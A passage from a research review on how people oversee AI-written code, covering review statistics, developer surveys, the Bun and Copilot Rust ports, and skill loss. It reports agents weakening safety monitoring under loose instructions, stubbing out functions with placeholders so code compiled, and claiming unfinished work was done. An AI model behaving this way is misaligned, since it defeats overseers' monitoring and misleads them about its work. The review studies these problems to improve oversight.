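Review comments per line of code fell by more than half, while the share of changes that somebody reviewed stayed about the same. Much of the fall came from changes getting longer. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but changes without traces of AI were 65% longer than in 2024, and those with traces were more than twice as long. In 2026, both groups received almost the same number of comments per change. Reviewers may be giving each change roughly the same amount of attention, regardless of its length.

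The gap in review rates between changes with and without traces of AI is less certain. It disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by their number of contributors, so a few busy projects may account for it. Their method also misses a lot of AI-written code because many tools leave no trace, so the "no trace" group certainly contains some AI-written changes. By the end of the study, they could link only 17% of changes to AI.

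The high-volume accounts show a clearer change in whether anyone reviewed the code at all. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so part of the drop comes from newer or less active projects. The accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2% over the same period. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much the accounts relied on AI.

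None of this proves that people understand the code less well. A reviewer who fully understands a sound change may have no comments on it. Comments would also become rarer if the code improved, if an AI reviewer had already raised the obvious points, or if colleagues discussed the change elsewhere. The line counts include automatically generated files, many of which reviewers reasonably skip. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a reason to look more closely at a project, which they propose to do by questioning the people responsible for it.

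### Who changes the code later

Someone usually has to understand code again after it is approved, because most programs need repairs and new features. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. People made most of the later modifications to the agents' code, whichever way the researchers counted them. When an agent modified this code, it was almost always the agent that had written it.

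Earlier studies had disagreed about who maintains AI-written code. One found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that AI had created, while another found that most follow-up fixes came from the same agent that wrote the code. The second study counted only verified fixes in the first 30 days, so it left out new features and later repairs. A modification under a person's name may also contain AI-written code, for the same reason that Bodkin and colleagues undercount such code. The finding is therefore better evidence of who takes responsibility for later changes than of who writes them.

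Comparing how long code stays unmodified can be an unreliable way to judge its quality, because the result can depend on how the analysis treats lines that change together. Rahman and colleagues compared code by people with code by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, in 22 defensible ways across projects. In 15 of them, Devin's code appeared to be modified sooner. But those analyses treated every line as independent evidence, even though one edit may replace a thousand lines at once. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they would expect by chance.

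Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than code written by people. This is mildly reassuring, but an overseer would need to know whether the code lasted because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

The reasons for modifications are also hard to establish from records. Keyword rules, which might count any message containing "fix" as a repair, suggested that people modified Devin's code for different reasons than they modified other people's code. No such difference appeared when language models were used to classify the same records. The models' labels matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other, while the keyword rules' labels matched human labels much less well.

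### What developers say they check

Surveys can cover behavior that leaves no public record, such as whether people read a command before letting an agent run it. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues, who work at two American universities, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Almost two-thirds of the participants lived in the United States.

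Of those surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. When they reviewed an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff, and 38% relied on automated tests. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

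An agent's actions need checking as well as its code, because an agent can read a password file or delete a database without leaving anything in the diff. Many tools ask the user's permission before such steps. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, including reading secret files and changing the settings of live systems, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would find it hard to reconstruct a harmful action afterwards.

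People who reviewed code carefully did not reliably review their agents' actions carefully. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, people who inspected diffs looked more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

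Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't show whether people heard of a problem before or after they began approving actions this way, and some may have learned of one because their own agent caused it. People working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

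These answers should be interpreted with some caution. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible, and some developers set their tools to allow such commands automatically. The researchers also discarded 251 responses that were completed too quickly. This filter may have removed some honest answers and kept some careless ones.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 build an application with their own tools. All but one of those surveyed had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain.

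We can infer little from the first of these figures about how often faults get through, since most experienced programmers have also accepted a colleague's bug at some point. A more useful finding from Latif and colleagues is that people who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. They may simply have rated themselves more favorably on both questions, although we would also expect this result if careful reading works.

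Developers in this study also tracked how much their agents cost to run, and this cost influenced whether they accepted a result or asked for another attempt. An overseer with a small budget may therefore approve code that a better-funded one would send back.

### Planning, watching and waiting

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All three work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The researchers found that developers oversaw an agent's work by setting limits before it started, planning it with the agent, monitoring it as it ran, and reviewing the result.

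Hardly anyone monitored an agent as it ran. Most focused on planning and then reviewed the finished work, often with shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after checking every line and finding that "they looked legit".

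Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that people can't check in full, but each has a predictable weakness. An agent can depart from its plan, and when an agent writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. One developer asked two agents the same question and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

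One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues made decisions that relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code behaved. Others let agents work freely on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Matching the effort to the stakes makes sense, as long as nobody later turns the prototype into a product.

Developers' accounts of monitoring differ between studies. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their usual way of working. Some drew a separate waiting stage, during which they planned other tasks, supervised other agents or, in one case, watched YouTube. Others read the agent's output for a while, turned to something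 else and looked again later.

These accounts are compatible if "watching" often means glancing. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also gave their agents small, quick jobs, which left little to watch. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Another possible explanation, then, is that experienced users stop checking each request and instead step in when something looks wrong. This works when an agent is visibly heading in the wrong direction, but it is too late when a single command does immediate damage.

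People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it. Some did so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only later, for instance when a cited article turned out not to exist. Participants could exchange many messages with an agent while writing little more than "yes" or "fix this". The interviewers asked specifically about such lapses, so the study can't show how common they are, but it suggests that companies shouldn't judge oversight by counting messages or approvals.

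### What practitioners think an overseer must know

Developers in these studies mostly emphasise knowing the system and its purpose. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that experienced programmers allow for security, speed and ease of maintenance without being told, while agents often overlook requirements that nobody has written down. An overseer therefore has to know the unwritten requirements well enough to state them beforehand, or at least to notice when the agent's code does not meet them.

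Park and colleagues found the same concern in 102 Reddit discussions about supervising agents. Developers wrote that they had to keep an agent on the task they intended, hold its code to their own standards, and maintain their understanding of a program they had not written. Some sketched the solution in rough code before giving it to the agent, so that they would know the design whatever the agent added. One still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand because this forced them to understand what the agent was building. The researchers chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so these habits are probably more careful than average.

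Overseers also need to know how their agents tend to fail. One of the developers interviewed at Microsoft relied on a sense of what the agent nearly always gets right and what it often gets wrong. Others had learned that an agent may lose track of its task in a long session, so they treated an unusually long run as a warning. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This knowledge goes out of date quickly because a new model may have different weaknesses.

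Overseers who rely on tests instead of reading the code still need knowledge, but of a different kind. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the designers wanted. This is close to de Moura's proposal that people should own the specifications, and it has the same difficulty, because somebody has to recognise what the tests leave out.

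Latif and colleagues found that developers understood AI-written code when they had written part of it themselves or when it followed conventions their team shared. Senior developers had no particular advantage. Shared conventions help because a reader who knows where a team always puts its permission checks can quickly see that one is missing. Many teams now write their conventions into instruction files for agents, but they seldom test whether those files have the intended effect.

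In an earlier study, Matthew Kam and colleagues (2025) drew up a broader list with help from 21 developers who were early and heavy users of AI. They grouped what the developers needed to know into four areas: using generative AI effectively, core software engineering, neighbouring engineering fields, and subjects outside engineering. This breadth fits the other interviews, in which people rarely described an overseer's job as knowing a programming language. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly expect design and critical review to matter more than fluency in a language, though they add that final approval still takes technical intuition.

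All of this is informed opinion. None of these studies tested whether people with the recommended knowledge find more faults in code, and in the experiment with postconditions, programming experience made no visible difference. The developers were also mostly supervising ordinary software projects, not agents that modify themselves, which may be why they said little about, for example, how many attempts an agent has had at passing a test.

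### How many faults get through

Developers' accounts of their reviewing and the project records could both be accurate. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people formally reviewed 71% of the changes with traces of AI in June 2026, but wrote only about one comment for every 700 lines they reviewed. The reviewers may have read everything and found little to object to, or they may have skimmed the code and approved it. The survey and the records also cover different developers.

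Self-reports in this area are hard to trust. In a 2025 experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. People who misjudge their own speed may well misjudge how carefully they read. Records avoid this problem, but they capture only the traces of a review and contain nothing about most of the actions that developers approve on their own computers.

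Even perfect records of reviewers' comments would not reveal how many faults reviewers miss, because that depends on how many there were to find. Suppose reviewers used to catch 10 real faults in every 10,000 lines and now catch 5:

| | Faults present | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Now, if the code has improved | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Now, if reviewers have become less careful | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |

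The last two rows would leave identical review records, although three times as many faults get through in one as in the other. Faults discovered later can help tell them apart. Chan and colleagues suggest tracing known defects back to see what review each had received. But some faults take years to appear, and those nobody finds are never counted.

A company that doesn't want to plant faults in its own code could estimate the number missed by having two people review the same changes separately. Software researchers borrowed this method from ecologists, who use it to count animals. If the first reviewer finds $a$ faults, the second finds $b$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

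$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}.$$

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first found, so probably found about half of all the faults, which makes the total about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain.

The estimate assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But both reviewers tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer could reduce this problem if they have different weaknesses and the person finishes reviewing before seeing what the AI found.

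## Case reports: large AI-written programs and how they were checked

One person reading 500 lines of code an hour would need 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks, to read 800,000 lines. In 2026 two well-known software teams released AI-written programs of about this size, so they had to decide what to check instead of reading every line. The overseer of a platform for a healthcare practice had a more basic problem, because she had no formal training in software engineering.

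### An operator who could not check the code by reading it

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) uses two interviews with this operator and six months of project records to reconstruct how she built and checked the platform. The platform handles scheduling and payroll, helps with note-taking, and must also control access, make backups and run audits. Coding agents wrote it, and she could not have built it without them.

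She controlled the work mainly by deciding what became permanent. The main agent started each session afresh, so it first re-read a rulebook and lists of unfinished tasks. She described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The finished change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the conversation. She then tried it on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached users until she approved it. The agents had no access to live data. They could propose new rules, but she decided which ones to keep.

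For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from several companies the same question. The ordinary reviews used the same family of models that wrote the code, so the writing and reviewing models may have shared blind spots.

Trying features out worked well for things she could see, such as a payroll page. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had finished, and had to rely on other software to tell her. The clearest failures happened there:

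- Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

The pass rate can be misleading because it leaves out checks that return nothing. Suppose 50 checks should run, of which 38 pass, 2 fail and 10 return nothing. The report would give a pass rate of 95% (38 out of 40), although only 76% of the 50 checks passed.

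An overseer can prevent most of these failures without reading code. For example, someone can restore a backup to a spare machine and open a few records. Ferris and Bonilla suggest asking whether a check tests the outcome itself, whether it ran, whether missing results would be visible, and how much harm it could do if it were wrong.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said, so her workflow also included recreating particular failures to confirm that the right test caught them.

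Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with 84 items from three public lists of security weaknesses and the US rules on health data. The checks covered 69 of them, or 82%, although nobody had consulted these references when creating the checks. That is impressive for an operator without training, but the models may have learned the public lists, so the coverage could reflect their knowledge more than hers. The coverage also doesn't show that the platform is secure, since a check can address the right subject and still miss the fault, as the backup monitors did.

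### Moving Bun to another language

Jarred Sumner knew his program far better. He created Bun, which runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, partly because its language, Zig, leaves programmers to free memory themselves. The Rust compiler rejects many of the mistakes they make in doing so. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

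Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned this into a guide, and other agents listed how long each piece of memory had to remain available. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files, at one point writing about 1,300 lines a minute.

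Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a block of memory while another library still needed it. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

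Sumner read much of the Rust code alongside the original Zig and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests had actually run, then merged about a million new lines. This check would have exposed the silent audit in the healthcare platform.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun, so Claude was rewriting software that its own harness depends on. Claude Code began using the Rust version on June 17, two months before Bun's stable release. Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence of this in an installed copy of Claude Code, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released.

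### The old program as a specification

A port, which moves a program to another language or platform, is easier to check than new software because people can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes the existing application as a specification, but warns that agents miss its hidden behaviour. With new software, somebody has to decide what each test should expect, and the designers may not know until they have tried a few versions.

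Bun also had a test suite with more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million assertions on Linux. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked with either version of Bun. Mature test suites often contain tests for past bugs, which preserve some of what developers learned from those bugs.

However, the agents used these same tests during development, reading the error messages and revising the code until everything passed. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about behaviour the tests don't cover. The size of the suite makes shortcuts less likely, and Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

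A faithful port can also carry over old faults. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, was already critical of Bun's code before the port, and his *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) calls code quality the main problem in the two projects' relationship. Kelley has a stake in the dispute, since Bun has abandoned Zig. But the agents copied at least one existing error, which made Bun read one place past the end of a list.

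### What the checks missed

By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In simplified form, one pair of lines was:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs the instruction inside the brackets. Rust removes the whole line from release builds, the versions ordinary users receive, so Bun no longer added the file. This sometimes broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it. The fault didn't appear in the builds developers use for debugging.

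Sumner had chosen a close translation partly so that people who knew the Zig code could understand the Rust. Here the resemblance hid the fault, and a reviewer comparing the lines would have needed to know Rust's rule about release builds to notice it.

Another fault appeared only in large projects. The agents had used a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. A comment beside the value contained the word "stand-in", so a text search for such words might have found the fault.

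The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, so the port may well have reduced the total number of bugs. But about 4% of the Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. Reviewers can search for that word and start there. After the merge, the team ran Bun's parsers, which read code and settings files, on 100 billion generated inputs. This led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

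Faults found after the stable release on August 20 (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026) are harder to trace to the port. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) lists 166 fixed issues but doesn't separate porting errors from other bugs. A Japanese migration log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), describes four things that stopped working after the upgrade, including settings files that the new version reads more strictly. Some of these may have been deliberate changes. Allam's *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (2026) mentions October security fixes to a decoder for compressed data and a list of trusted certificates, neither of which clearly stems from the port.

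Writing the code took 11 days, but the stable release came 14 weeks after the merge. During that time, the number of open pull requests from Bun's bot rose from 1,277 on July 9 to 2,475 on July 27, according to Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). Lockwood also argues that Sumner's cost estimate of $165,000 leaves out the testing machines and the later work by Anthropic's staff.

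Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the bot made 15,800 commits (recorded changes) in one month, while Sumner made 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Both critics are outsiders, and neither shows that the merged code is bad. But Sumner's knowledge of Bun was an important safeguard during the port, and it will cover less and less of the program if nobody follows these later changes.

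### One component at a time

GitHub made each decision smaller when it rewrote the Copilot runtime, the harness that manages sessions, tools and model calls for its Copilot agents. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes replacing the runtime with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. As with Bun, agents were rewriting software that they run on. According to Engineer's Codex, the work took about three and a half months, $120,000 in model use and roughly three weeks of Stephen Toub's own time.

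Sumner had replaced everything at once to avoid writing temporary code connecting the old and new parts. GitHub instead moved one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the port, so users could try each part soon after it was written. If something broke, the team had fewer recent changes to suspect.

The pull requests were still large. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 of them, checked by automated tests and human reviewers. That works out to an average of more than 6,000 lines of Rust each, about eight times the average reviewed change with traces of AI in the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that nobody read all 800,000 lines. Jovanović also objects that GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer" and a team of agents,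 although Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

### Instructions that permit too much

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An instruction usually states the desired result but leaves out most of what should stay the same. If someone asks an agent to make a slow program faster, for example, the agent might turn off the logs that slow it down. The request doesn't forbid this, though an experienced colleague would probably ask first.

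Sumner encountered a less serious version of the problem. Agents told to get all the parts of Bun to compile replaced functions that had errors with placeholders that compiled but did none of their work. Agents also disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discard changes. Sumner banned those commands by name, along with every other version-control command that didn't save a specific file. The broader rule is safer because it also covers commands that nobody thought to list.

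Whoever instructs an agent should specify what it may change as well as what it should achieve, and tell it to stop and ask if it can't finish within those limits. Changes to monitoring should need separate, explicit approval, so that the agent can't infer permission from the wording of an ordinary task.

Even precise instructions work only if the agent follows them. When Bun's tests overloaded the machine, Sumner used the operating system to limit their memory and processing power, because the job needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". The healthcare platform's agents had no access to live data, so they could not have exposed it by misreading an instruction. But the platform's repair monitor had permission to act on its own classifications, so one mistake led to repeated disruption.

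### Which knowledge mattered

The healthcare operator's most useful knowledge was of the requirements. She could tell whether a feature did what the practice needed, and an expert programmer from outside might not have been able to. She did not know how backups and monitors fail, and she learned some of this only after they had failed.

For Bun, the old program and its tests already contained most of the requirements. Sumner's knowledge of the architecture and its history mattered more, because it let him identify memory as the weak point and led to rules for handling it before the translation began. The gaps were in the details of how Rust differs from Zig and in how the new version behaved in very large projects. GitHub's approach also depended on someone knowing the architecture well enough to tell which components could move without breaking the others.

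Sumner didn't need to read every line, but the sample was useful because he could read code. Someone who knew neither Zig nor Rust could not have judged whether the AI reviewers were finding real discrepancies.

These accounts can't show that the checks caused the projects to succeed. The people describing the work also had reasons to present it favourably. Sumner works for the company that sells Claude, and Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The healthcare operator was describing her own system, although Ferris and Bonilla compared her account with the records where they could. Sumner and Toub estimate that their ports would have taken a year or more without agents, but no team did the same work by hand for comparison.

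Teams are also less likely to write about ports they abandon. Lockwood points out that two other well-publicised AI-written programs, a compiler from Anthropic and a web browser from Cursor, had received no changes for months. These may have been finished experiments rather than abandoned projects. Companies could provide better evidence of how often such projects fail by announcing a port and its planned checks before starting, then publishing the faults found over the following year, whether or not the port succeeded.

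## How the skill is learned and lost

Sumner could judge Claude's translation of Bun because of years spent writing and repairing the original code. Whoever oversees Bun next may never get that practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem among people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft.

Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle what goes wrong. But people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they can recall that knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore be a beginner again when they have to take over. By then the system is already behaving strangely, and controlling it requires more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand,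 and that later generations would lack their skills. The systems that need human help least often may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Most experiments on AI and programming test whether people fail to learn a skill. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from other professions.

### Learning a new tool with an AI at hand

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could consult a GPT-4o chatbot that would write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

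The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. (The paper gives the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points.) The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. People without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them this skill. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

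Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
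| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts did as well as those without AI. Those who kept asking it for repairs took the longest and learned the least, so spending more time on a problem doesn't guarantee learning. The groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been people who already asked better questions.

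People using the chatbot still had to decide what to ask and where to put the answer. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which require less of this, to harm learning more. Anthropic adds that AI may speed up work people already know how to do but make it slower for them to learn new skills. If so, a company's output could rise for years before the company noticed a shortage of people able to check it.

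The loss looks smaller in Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues' *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026). Each of 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, did one programming task with AI and another without. With AI, the typical participant completed more than twice as much of the task. When asked about their own code, the median participant answered 87.5% of questions correctly with AI and 100% without. Participants may have had more code to remember with AI because they finished more of the task.

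### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

Agents take over more of the work than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

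Afterwards the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own programs. They then had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, and both groups now had only the chatbot.

The agent users had finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot users, but they understood their code much less. Their average comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference for an experiment of this kind. On the second task they scored only slightly higher, although they started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first program, the chatbot users did better.

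On the comprehension questions, agent users did worse at recognising which elements and passages their programs contained and at saying what a passage was for. The gap did not persist on questions about how the page would behave if a particular piece of code changed, which are the closest to what an overseer has to work out before approving a diff. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people remember less of a program an agent wrote, but weaker evidence that they reason less well about code in front of them.

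Students who did better on an initial quiz about web programming also understood their finished programs better, whichever tool they used. But with an agent, novices submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students, so a manager who looked only at the code could not have told who understood it.

Comprehension also varied with how the students worked with the agent. Those who at some point translated the requirements into technical instructions scored 74%, while those who pasted in the requirements scored 65%, though both groups had similar prior skill. Students who accepted edits one file at a time scored 78%. Those who let edits through by typing the next request scored 62%, but they also knew less at the start. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored only 64%, which fits poorly with the Trio results. Perhaps they asked because they were already confused.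 Most students used more than one approach, and Balepur and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory.

### How long the difference lasts

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 students immediately after three short programming tasks and again 48 hours later. Students with ChatGPT wrote better programs than students with ordinary web search, scoring 89% against 69%. But they answered fewer questions about the work correctly in the immediate test (41% against 53%), and the gap remained two days later (39% against 52%).

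Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the AI group did worse because it had learned less to begin with. This suggests that what people do while working matters more than a refresher afterwards, although two days is short compared with a career.

Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues got a different result in 2023 with novices learning Python. Those who had an AI code generator wrote better programs and showed no significant loss of retention, either immediately or a week later. They also had to modify each program by hand after writing it, which may be why the AI did no visible harm to their learning.

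Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies of AI in computing education. According to the summary in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026), they found a recurring trade-off between completing tasks and understanding them. They also found that AI can help people learn to explain and debug code when teachers structure its use. The experiments described here fit that summary, but nearly all of their participants were students or were learning something new.

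### How experts lose a skill

A 2014 study of pilots provides a more direct test of Bainbridge's argument. Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is worrying because overseeing software consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

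Doctors may have lost some of their skill at colonoscopy within months of starting to use AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during the procedure. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

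*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) reports a survey of 48 people, mostly software engineers. Respondents said that with AI they less often use a debugger, search documentation, break problems into parts or discuss technical questions with colleagues. Those with at least five years' experience reported larger differences. Programmers learn how systems fail through these activities, but the survey did not test whether anyone's skill had declined.

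Junior developers describe a similar trade-off. Most of those interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. They also asked senior colleagues fewer questions about syntax or which library to use, and their remaining questions were about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. That could be an improvement, since these are the subjects an overseer most needs to know and an AI is least likely to find written down.

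AI also lets people practise things they would otherwise never have tried. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers reported learning new skills along the way. Their accounts suggest that AI does not only take skill away, though the survey did not check what they could now do without AI.

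### Practice that keeps people thinking

The same AI can help or hinder learning, depending on what it leaves people to do. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, those who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers largely removed the harm. In programming, Alimena cites a randomised seven-week study of 124 students in which structured use of AI produced better reasoning and programming logic than unguided use.

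One simple way to practise is to predict what a program will do before running it. Sue Sentance and colleagues tested a teaching method built around this on about 500 pupils aged 11 to 14. After 8 to 12 weeks, the pupils did better on a programming test than a comparison group. The method also had pupils investigate and modify the programs, so the result does not isolate the effect of predicting. Catherine Crouch and colleagues tested prediction more directly in physics teaching, and found that students who predicted the outcome of a classroom demonstration understood it better than students who only watched.

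Overseers can also practise by explaining a change unaided. In a 2018 review of 64 studies, Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that prompting learners to explain material to themselves had a moderate benefit across many subjects. An overseer could close the agent's summary, write three sentences on what a diff changes, what depends on it and how it might fail, and then compare them with the code for feedback. If the agent writes the explanation, the overseer loses most of the practice.

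Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practise on a simulator. The equivalent for developers is regular work without AI. Debugging is a sensible task to practise, since Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap there. But a rule against using AI during practice may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Those participants were paid and recruited online, but employees with deadlines also have reasons to break the rule. A company may have to switch the AI off during practice hours and allow for the slower work.

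### Training on planted faults

Bainbridge held that people need feedback as well as practice. Ordinary code review gives very little feedback, since someone who approves a faulty change may hear about it months later or never. Planted faults solve this problem because the trainer knows where they are and can tell reviewers which ones they missed.

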